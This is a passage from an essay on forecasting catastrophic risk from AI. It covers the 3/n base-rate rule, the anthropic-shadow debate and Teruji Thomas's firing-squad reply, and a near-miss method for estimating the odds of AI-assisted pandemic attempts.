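The record for nuclear weapons is longer, going back to 1945. By a statistical rule of thumb, if an event has never happened in n years, its yearly risk is probably below 3/n, which is about 3.7% for 81 years. This means nuclear war was unlikely in any given year, but the yearly risk could still have been nearly a hundred times the 0.04% in the table above. The record is also a weak guide to the risk in a future where AI advises generals.

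Researchers also disagree about whether survivors can learn anything from having survived. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom described an "anthropic shadow", which arises because people can only look back on a history that left them alive. If a type of disaster kills everyone, every observer will find a record without one, whether the risk was tiny or enormous. On this view, a record without such disasters is not evidence of safety.

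The philosopher Teruji Thomas has argued that the absence of an outcome can be evidence even for someone who could not have observed that outcome. The traditional example for this view is a firing squad in which fifty marksmen aim at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner could never have observed being killed, but still has excellent reason to think that the marksmen missed on purpose.

Estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on whether humanity's survival so far counts as evidence. If one theory implies an extinction risk of 0.1% a year and another implies 5%, the probability of surviving 80 years is 92% on the first and 1.7% on the second. If the two theories start out equally likely, counting survival as evidence lowers confidence in the more dangerous one from 50% to under 2%. Confidence stays at 50% if survival is not counted, on the grounds that any observer was bound to find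 that humanity had survived.

The firing squad seems the better analogy. If the world were very dangerous, there probably wouldn't be anybody here to ask the question, and it is hard to see why we should ignore that. The soldier analogy is misleading because an interviewer who speaks only to soldiers who came home knows that others may have died and has not counted them, whereas humanity has only one history, which nobody selected from a group that included failed ones. But philosophers still disagree about how to treat one's own existence as evidence, and a cautious forecaster might give the anthropic shadow some weight.

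The dispute matters less for stopping catastrophes than for extinction. A collapse that left 400 million people alive, or a permanent ban after a smaller disaster, would leave plenty of observers to notice that AI development had ended. So on either view, the absence of these disasters is ordinary evidence about how likely they are. That evidence is still weak, because AI has been able to help attackers for only a few years, and future AI will be more capable.

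Smaller events are more informative, and an epidemic with 100,000 deaths leaves nearly everyone alive to count it. Failed attempts are better still. Nuclear regulators in the United States have long studied near misses at power stations to see how many further failures would have led to a meltdown, and the same method could work here. If 100 groups a year try to start a pandemic with AI's help, and one in ten gets through each of four stages, there will be about one success per century:

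100 × 0.1⁴ = 0.01 a year

Investigators would see about ten groups a year pass the first stage and one pass the second. Within a few years they could estimate the chance of passing the early stages and make an informed guess about the later ones, without waiting for a pandemic. But they would first have to find the groups, and each AI company can see only what happens on its own systems.
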